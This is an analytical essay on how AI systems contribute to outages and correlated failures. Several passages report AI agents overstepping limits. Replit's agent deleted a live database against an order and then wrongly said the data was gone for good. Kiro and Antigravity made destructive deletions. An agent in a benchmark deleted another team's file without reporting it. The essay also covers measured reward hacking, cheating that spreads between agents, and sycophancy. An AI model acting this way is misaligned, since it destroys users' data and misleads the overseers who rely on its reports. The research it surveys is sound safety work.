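If CyberCube's figures are roughly right, how much people depended on the affected systems explains the differences better than how many people used them. Microsoft's outage affected millions of accounts at companies, courts, hospitals and governments, but most people could telephone, use another app or wait. Office Watch reports that no email was lost. CrowdStrike's update hit less than 1% of Windows computers, but these included the machines that airlines, hospitals and banks needed to operate. Insurance terms complicate the comparison, however, because many policies pay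 only after an outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours, and some do not cover an outside provider's technical failure at all.

The CrowdStrike outage also shows how much an organisation's preparation can matter. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million, while American Airlines largely recovered within a day or so. Delta and CrowdStrike disagreed over whether the faulty update or Delta's slow recovery was to blame for the damage. Both airlines had the same update, so differences in their systems and staff must explain much of the gap between them.

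### What carries over to AI services

AI companies also run central services that they can change for all users at once. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed new monitoring software across its computer clusters. The software overloaded the systems that controlled those clusters, and ChatGPT and the company's other services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. The fault did not depend on how capable the models were and could have happened at any large online company.

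AI services also share providers with the rest of the economy. Microsoft's assistant Copilot failed along with email in November 2026, and *Microsoft Outage* (Haranas, Burke and Millward, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected. A company that switches from one AI model to another may therefore still depend on the same cloud, login system or email service.

AI providers probably have less spare capacity than email providers, because the chips that run large models are expensive and providers have a strong reason to keep them in use. Suppose three equal providers each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its users move to the other two, each of those needs 105% of its capacity and fails as well. If all three had started at 60%, the remaining two would each need 90% and could keep running. Something like this may have happened on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT,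 Claude and Perplexity all had outages within hours. TechCrunch suggested that ChatGPT's users had overwhelmed the other two, but nobody confirmed it.

Faults can be easier to repair when a company runs a model on its own servers. Once the company knows that something is wrong, it can restore the previous version without visiting millions of customers' computers.

An AI failure can differ from an outage because the system can keep answering while its answers get worse. Ordinary monitoring checks whether a service responds and how fast, but seldom whether the response is right. In a small example from October 2025, AWS's customer support site could bypass an account system that failed to respond, but that system returned invalid responses instead, so the site locked out legitimate users.

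In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three separate faults had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One fault, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users complained, but the company's tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Faults in a more capable model may therefore go unnoticed for longer.

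Silent faults can do as much harm as a major outage. If an assistant that answers 10 million questions a day stops for a day, everyone who asked a question knows it went unanswered. If a fault instead makes an extra 2% of its answers wrong and nobody notices for 30 days, it gives 6 million more wrong answers to people who may rely on them. Restoring the old version would stop the extra errors, but it would not identify the patients, customers or employees who had already acted on the wrong answers.

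## What happens when AI agents work inside systems that others depend on?

A wrong answer from a chatbot does damage only when somebody acts on it, but an agent acts by itself, so its mistake can reach everyone who depends on the system it is changing. In the second half of 2025, three coding agents made unwanted deletions that caused different amounts of damage, and the quality of the models explains little of the difference.

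### Three deletions

In November 2025 a Greek photographer was using Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to build a program for sorting pictures. He asked it to clear some temporary files, and it erased his entire D: drive. He told The Register that he had copies of most of the files elsewhere.

Four months earlier, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, had been trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps from requests in plain English. On the ninth day, the agent erased his app's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without his approval. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then reported that the data was gone for good, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began automatically separating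 development databases from live ones.

The third deletion happened inside Amazon Web Services (AWS). In mid-December, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

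| Agent | What it could delete | Who depended on it | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | One man's drive | Its owner | Files without a second copy |
| Replit's agent | A live database | Lemkin and the users of a trial app | Lost time, since the data came back |
| Kiro | A working AWS service | Customers tracking their cloud spending in one Chinese region | 13 hours without the service |

An instruction such as Lemkin's order to change nothing works only if the model follows it. Summer Yue's agent had likewise lost her request to confirm before it touched her email. A permission doesn't depend on the model, because other software enforces it. If the agent's account cannot delete the live database, the data is protected from deletion through that account even when the model loses or misinterprets an instruction. Replit gave its customers this kind of protection by separating the two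 databases.

An agent's permissions limit what it can destroy, but how much the loss matters depends on who relies on what was destroyed. The December interruption lasted nearly as long as AWS's worldwide outage in October, but the October fault hit a database that much of AWS relied on. In December, customers in one region could not view a cost report. The photographer may have come closer to a permanent loss than any of those customers, although he was working alone and AWS is one of the largest technology businesses in the world.

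Suppose an engineer's account can change 20 systems, of which one serves a million people and the other 19 serve 100 each. An agent using that account has the same small chance of wiping each system, so a wipe would affect about 50,000 people on average. If the company shuts the agent out of the largest system, that average falls to 100 and the expected harm falls by 99.8%. A model that makes half as many mistakes would only halve the expected harm. However, the largest system may be where the company most wants help. The company also has to know which system others rely on, and the developers whose builds broke when the left-pad package was removed did not.

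### Was Kiro to blame?

Sources told the Financial Times, in a report published in February 2026, that AWS had treated AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and given them the same permissions. The engineer had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Employees also described another disruption involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without stepping in.

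Amazon had been pushing its staff to use Kiro since it launched the tool in July 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Nothing published connects that goal with the engineer's decision in December. But an agent has more chances to go wrong when most of a company's developers use one, and if each agent inherits its user's permissions, the company has extended those permissions to agents without anyone deciding to.

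Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a command typed by hand. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. The company called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. It also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and that it had received no inquiries from customers.

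The two sides also disagreed about whether the second disruption affected AWS. Amazon's blog post called the claim that it did "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

Both accounts of the December deletion can be true, because the agent chose a drastic repair and the permissions allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but we don't know whether a person would have. Comparing error rates for people and agents would help, but Amazon has published none. Afterwards AWS required a colleague's review for access to live systems, which The Decoder finds hard to reconcile with simple user error. But the new rule would have caught a human's mistake as well, so it doesn't show that AI was the cause, only that AWS thought one person's judgement, with or without an agent, was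 too little protection for a live system.

### Amazon's shop in March 2026

A few weeks later, Amazon's retail website had four incidents of the highest severity in one week. In the worst, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed the outage to an erroneous "software code deployment", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of another Financial Times article. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently" (Fortune, 2026) and asked them to attend a weekly meeting that was usually optional.

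The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for that meeting. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one failure could damage a lot. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of these incidents and new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025, and that somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

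Amazon published a rebuttal saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI, although the Financial Times had reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

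Some of this conflict comes from wording. If an engineer types a change after taking an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted but not AI-written. The periods also differ, since Amazon's rebuttal covers outages over one week, while the note described a trend over months. The dispute about sign-off is harder to reconcile, and either one side is wrong or the plan changed. The deletion from the note doesn't settle much, because Amazon might have removed the line for being mistaken or for being embarrassing.

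The only figures for lost orders come from Business Insider, which cited an internal Amazon review. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* quotes nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors from an incident on 2 March in which customers saw wrong delivery times. The review listed Amazon's tool Q as a primary contributor. Amazon has not published the review, and its rebuttal gives no figures. This was probably the incident with the outdated wiki, though nobody has confirmed it. If so, Amazon's public statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own review.

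AI may still account for only a small share of the lost orders. Business Insider's headline attributed "millions of lost orders" to all of Amazon's mishaps combined. If that means at least two million, the 2 March incident caused at most 6% of them. A lost order is also not always a lost sale, because the shopper can come back the next day.

Restricting the agent's permissions would not have helped in the wiki case, because the tool only gave advice and the mistake reached the shop through the engineer's permissions. Amazon conceded that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. A limit on how much any single change can affect, whoever makes it, would have reduced the harm.

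### Repairs that arrive faster than tests

By late 2026, AI could disrupt an organisation without touching its systems. Models had become very good at finding software flaws, and attackers could use similar models, so organisations hurried to install patches. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 staff patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

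In Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov, a security company co-founder, said emergency patches are dangerous because they go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

The effects of patch volume and haste multiply. If each patch had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious breakdown, an organisation that installed 170 in a month would have a 16% chance of at least one, and an organisation that installed 1,400 would have a 75% chance. If haste also doubled the risk of each patch, the 75% would rise to 94%. These rates are invented, and no organisation installs every patch Microsoft issues, but the risk would still grow with the number of patches even if staff were more careful.

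In mid-November a cluster of American outages made this a political issue. Microsoft's email failure came first, though its cause was a bug from July. These followed within days:

| Date in November 2026 | What failed | Cause that the operator gave |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Air traffic control, which halted flights nationwide | A new router that flooded an old network with data |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase's online banking | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
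| 16 | United Airlines' departures | An internal technology problem |
| 17 | Apple Music and the App Store | An internal update |
| 17 | The National Security Agency's classified network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The details officials confirmed are fairly general. Tucker and Toropin (2026) report in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems, and that "there are things like this that happen". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said AI had created pressure to patch everything at once. He thought the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, but called for further investigation. The NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation" during maintenance.

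The evidence linking botched patches to particular outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Warner's team told Fortune that such patches were linked to the failures at the NSA and the banks (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The Washington Sun, citing three anonymous sources, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated the newspaper's claim misleading and the wider patching explanation unproven, on the grounds that official accounts contradict it.

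JPMorgan's statement is compatible with the report, because a hurried patch can introduce a software bug. "Scheduled routine maintenance" fits an emergency repair less well, but agencies do install patches during maintenance. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports JPMorgan's statement that other banks were affected only where they were party to a transaction with it, so they need no separate explanation. The halt to flights fits the report least well because, according to Gatz (2026), in *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks*, the router was part of a planned replacement of copper lines with fibre.

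Officials came close to ruling out a cyberattack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile activity, and Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said he was 98% certain (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Bank regulators and the FBI were still checking. Officials also said the outages were unrelated, but they could still share a background, just as icy roads can lead to ten separate crashes in a morning without any crash causing another.

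The cluster may also have been partly chance. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about failing services, received nearly 6 million from Americans in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over 30 days, when five is typical. If outages are independent and five a month is normal, about one week in nine will have three or more. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common, and that cascading failures were decades old and had nothing to do with AI writing code. This is a good objection to blaming AI-written code, but a weaker one to the patching explanation, in which AI only finds the flaws.

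### Would waiting have been worse?

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, accepts that hurried patches break things but thinks organisations have to go through this phase. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He also expects the surge in flaws to peak and then subside as organisations fix the underlying problems. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, instead told Forlini that the breakages were a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

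Who is right depends on how soon attackers would strike. Suppose a full test takes a week. Installing the patch untested carries a 2% chance of a $5 million outage, an expected cost of $100,000. Testing first cuts that chance to 0.2%, or $10,000, but leaves the flaw open for a week, and a break-in would cost $50 million. If the chance of a break-in that week is 1%, waiting has an expected cost of $510,000 and the bank should patch at once. If it is 0.1%, waiting has an expected cost of $60,000 and the bank should test first. The two choices have the same expected cost when the chance is 0.18%.

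Most flaws may fall below such a threshold. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026, and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. That share leaves out attacks nobody noticed, and it might have been much higher if organisations had patched more slowly. Still, it suggests that a bank could repair the most dangerous flaws at once, the only ones Steinhauer's bridge comparison fits, and test the other repairs first, if it could tell the two groups apart in time.

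A bank that considers only the harm to itself will also tend to install patches too quickly or too slowly. When JPMorgan's systems failed, customers elsewhere waited for payments. JPMorgan's calculation leaves out that harm, as well as the harm to others if thieves steal data through a flaw it left open. Installing a patch on a few machines first, as CrowdStrike began to do after its faulty update in 2024, reduces the risk of an outage without leaving every machine exposed for a week.

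### Capability multiplied by dependence

Different permissions would have changed almost everything about the three deletions, but a more capable model would have made little difference unless it was also more careful. The patching problem, by contrast, arose because models became more capable. If they had found no more flaws in 2026 than people did in 2025, organisations would have had far fewer patches to install.

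How much harm each bad patch could do then depended on how many people relied on the system. With the invented rates above, the expected number of breakdowns rises from 0.17 a month to 2.8, about sixteen times as many. That means about 260 more disruptions to somebody's day each month if 100 people rely on the system, and about 26 million more if 10 million do. The same advance in flaw-finding is a nuisance in the first organisation and a national problem in the second, so the harm can't be divided into a share caused by capability and a share caused by dependence.

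This counts against the claim that scale and dependence predict harm better than capability does, at least for harm over time. Banks already had millions of customers and ageing software in 2025, and the biggest change over the following year was in the flaws that models could find. Comparing organisations in the same month supports the claim, because they all faced similar models, so differences in dependence and preparation would explain why some failures mattered more. The evidence that patches have increased is solid, but the second half of the chain still depends on incident reports that JPMorgan and the NSA have not published. Greater capability could also reduce harm. If a model tested each repair on a copy of the bank's system as quickly as it found the flaw, the bank could patch early without installing untested repairs.

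## Do better and more widely shared models make failures rarer or larger?

Better models could reduce the harm from rushed repairs and careless deletions by making fewer mistakes. But if organisations all switch to the same few good models, they may make the remaining mistakes at the same time, which could increase the harm.

### Do more capable agents misbehave less often?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it satisfies the automatic check on a task without doing the task properly, or oversteps its limits to finish. Each model's score is its average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.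 In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
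| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models is nearly eightyfold, far too wide to be chance. Smaller gaps are uncertain. For example, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon.

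Newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Greater capability may explain the drop, but the newer models also had new training, which may have included training against cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found no such improvement in tests where models had to break into simulated computer systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear relationship between capability and the rate of cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, three successive OpenAI models cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of 475 runs each, and these differences are small enough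 to be chance. AISI concluded that a developer's training methods matter a great deal. It also warned that cheating at a constant rate could do more harm over time, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

The operator's instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran the same 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. More capable models make fewer plain errors on the tasks that capability tests measure, but capability is a poor guide to how often an agent will cheat.

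### How shared failures add up

Suppose N people use a model, and each has a chance p of suffering a failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not they happen together. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two users' failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide, the two extremes in the earlier example of a million users. The part before the bracket is the variance of independent failures, to which each user contributes p(1 − p). The bracket adds the shared part, because each user's failure can coincide with those of N − 1 others.

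With that example's million users and failure chance of 0.001, independent failures average about 1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the correlation is only 0.01, the bracket is about 10,000, and the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of that, 100, to give about 3,200. Such a correlation is hard to notice in a few users because, when one user has a failure, the chance that another particular user has one in the same year rises from 0.1% to only about 1.1%.

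A shared fault that strikes one year in ten and affects 1% of users would produce roughly this correlation. In a bad year 10,000 people would have a failure, and in other years nobody would. Suppose a better model replaces this one, and its shared fault strikes only one year in 1,000 but affects 10% of users. The expected number of failures falls from 1,000 a year to 100. But the correlation rises to about 0.1, so the standard deviation is still about 3,200, and a bad year now affects 100,000 people.

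Failures have become both rarer and larger. Suppose a new model fails a hundredth as often as an old one, but each failure affects ten times as many people. If the harm from a failure is proportional to the number of people affected, the new model does a tenth as much harm on average. If the harm grows with the square of that number, perhaps because everyone needs the same help at once, the two models do equal harm on average.

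### Why a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can make decisions worse even when no such widespread failure occurs, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

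In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Each firm ranks applicants using either its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. There are three applicants, two good and one bad, and the rankings place the bad one as follows:

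| Place of the bad applicant | A firm's own ranking | The algorithm's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 40% |
| Third | 50% | 50% |

The algorithm is clearly better for a single firm because it is half as likely to rank the bad applicant first. If both firms use it, the firm that chooses first makes a bad hire 10% of the time. The other firm has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is bad 40% of the time. On average, each firm has a 25% chance of a bad hire.

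If both use their own rankings, the firm that chooses first makes a bad hire 20% of the time. The other firm can do so only if the bad applicant is still available, which has an 80% chance. Its own ranking then puts that person above the remaining good applicant 35% of the time (the 20% in first place plus half of the 30% in second). This gives 80% × 35% = 28%, and an average of 24%. The same arithmetic gives a firm's chance of a bad hire in every combination:

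| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 24% | 26% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 17% | 25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. A second, independent ranking is valuable because it does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

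Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better overall if both used the human evaluators. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem, because its second choice is good too.

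The theorem proves that a loss is possible, not that it is large, and the loss in the example is one percentage point. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare".

### Does monoculture shut people out?

A more common objection is that if all firms use the same algorithm, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this is mistaken, although Raghavan helped prove the theorem five years earlier. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however many algorithms the firms use. And an applicant who narrowly misses out at one firm may be the best one left for the next, even if both firms rank applicants identically.

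Different algorithms can exclude people in ways that a single shared one can't. If every firm's algorithm ranks an applicant second, but each has a different first choice, that applicant may get no job. Hedden and Raghavan also consider three applicants competing for two jobs. A given applicant is jobless in two of the six possible orders if the firms share one ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs if they use two separate rankings. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance is one in three either way.

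A shared hiring algorithm is more dangerous for a minority if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, because that group then has no other way to get a job. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but several different ones still might. Discrimination is also easier to find and correct when there is only one ranking to examine.

Hedden and Raghavan do accept two advantages of using several algorithms. Their errors partly cancel out, and they are more likely to give unfamiliar kinds of applicants a chance. A single system that combines all the algorithms could do as well or better, but nobody knows whether that is practical. (If the combined system failed, of course, it would fail for everyone.)

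The argument about exclusion is convincing where the number of places is fixed. If exactly ten people go without a job every year, the total cannot vary, so the concern based on the variance formula does not apply. But the number of customers whose accounts banks wrongly freeze is not fixed, nor is the number of patients whose warning signs an assistant misses. In those settings, a shared error can increase the total rather than only change who is harmed.

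### How similar are different models' mistakes?

If models from different companies make different mistakes, an organisation can protect itself by using several. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, one answered by 349 models and the other by 71. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the second set, the figures were 60% and 33%.

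Kim and colleagues found that pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even after adjusting for shared developers. Among the 71 models, a one standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, and having the same developer with 2.2 points more. Among the 349 models, having the same developer had the larger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

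Kim and colleagues also had models rank real CVs for up to 20 simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. When each of 20 firms picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if rankings were random. By Hedden and Raghavan's argument, this shows who misses out on interviews but not that fewer people find work. The result matters more when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, partly because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

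Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who give a coin toss a 50% chance therefore make the same error every time, so some of the 0.77 comes from events nobody could have predicted.

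### More capable traders, more similar trades

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. Capability scores explained about half of the variation in how similar pairs of models were in this remaining behaviour, though the exact share depended on the capability test used. Having the same developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two strong models from different companies behave more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

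They also estimate how far using more models helps. Dividing the variance formula by N² gives the variance of an average:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one model's behaviour. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In their data, a single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010.

The evidence for the conclusion about developers is weak. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs formed by the seven models can have shared a developer, which is too few to rule out an effect. Some models also ranked differently on the two capability measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano came near the bottom on a test of knowledge and reasoning but near the top in users' ratings.

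In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues filled simulated markets with copies of one model and traders who bought and sold at random. As the models replaced the random traders, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary claiming that the official estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. With models making all the trades, prices were now five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone.

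This illustrates how a shared error can turn a helpful trader into a harmful one, but it does not test whether greater capability makes the problem worse. Every trader received the same commentary, with an instruction to use the lower value, and no market included models from more than one company. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction least often, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

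### Correlated compared with what?

Models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are so easy that two models never miss them, and each model misses 60% of the rest. Each is then wrong on 30% of the test. Even if neither model's answer to any question depends on the other's, both are wrong on 18% of questions (half of 60% × 60%), twice the 9% expected if each model's errors were spread randomly across the whole test.

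*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Two of the three researchers had worked on the earlier studies of monoculture.

The result also depends on which models researchers include. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, because the method treated any question that all of them missed as hard. The correlation reappeared once they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement, so calculation alone cannot show how much agreement is too much. That also requires a judgement about how much to expect.

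When two models fail together, the harm is the same whatever the cause. If both miss the same tumour, the patient is just as badly off even if the scan was hard to read. The cause does matter for the remedy, because a third model will help if the first two share a blind spot, but not if the scan is too hard for any system to read.

Some of the overlap seems avoidable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their answers compressed together. Models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, even after the researchers adjusted for how tempting each mistake was, which they estimated from the other models' wrong answers. The link was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong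 answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

Gaps in shared training data are harder to fix. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that retraining on the same data can produce models with different mistakes if the mistakes came from chance during training, but not if the data lacks the relevant cases. If one person in 1,000 has a rare condition, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Every model trained on that sample would then lack the same information. With 5,000 people, the chance falls below 1%.

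### Agents that copy each other

Failures can also become correlated through contact between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

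Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where the rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not. Some of these rates are high partly because Vaid told agents that work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Still, a company that tests one agent at a time could measure a low p and miss the high ρ that appears when it connects hundreds of them.

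### Can capability and scale be separated?

When the number of users N is large and the failure probability p is small, the expected number of failures is Np and the standard deviation is close to N√(ρp), where ρ is the correlation between users' failures. If a model gains ten times as many users and becomes ten times as reliable, the expected number stays the same, but the standard deviation rises about threefold. The model would have to become a hundred times as reliable to keep the standard deviation constant. The number of users therefore affects the worst years more than reliability does, which supports the claim about scale as long as the correlation does not fall as users join.

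A better model attracts more users (a higher N) and makes fewer plain errors (a lower p), but it may also share more of its remaining errors with rivals (a higher ρ). The evidence for this last effect is the weakest, because it depends on how researchers adjust for difficulty. If the best model always had the most users, researchers could not use records of harm to separate the effects of capability and reach, because equations based on either would fit the records equally well.

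Researchers could measure how capability affects average harm by comparing failures per user before and after a company replaces a product's model, or between customers on its cheap model and customers on its best one. This would reveal much less about the worst case, because a shared fault that occurs one year in 1,000 would almost certainly not appear in the comparison, and one company's records can't show whether its rivals' models would fail at the same time.

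## Does pressure for revenue raise the risk?

The need for money can influence when a company releases a model, how many people get it and when the company withdraws it. A firm that earns almost nothing may feel this pressure more than a profitable one, because it has to grow before its investors' money runs out.

### Five routes from money to harm

| Route | Evidence it would leave | Innocent explanation |
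|---|---|---|
| Earlier release | Shortened tests, or a launch date that took priority over them | The remaining tests had little left to find |
| Optimising for engagement (how much people use a product) | Training or design goals based on use or approval | Staff believed that a popular product was a helpful one |
| Ignored warnings | Objections from staff, and replies that cite cost or schedule | Somebody objects to almost every launch |
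| Reluctance to withdraw a product | A long gap between learning of harm and acting | The cause was unclear, or users relied on the product |
| Thinner staffing | Fewer safety staff for each user | Software had taken over some of their work |

Most of this evidence shows what a company did but not why. Amazon's target for staff use of its coding agent, for example, is clear evidence of pressure, but nobody has connected it to the agent's deletion of a live system. To attribute a failure to pressure for revenue, an investigator needs a record of the company's reasons or a comparison of firms under different amounts of pressure.

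### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

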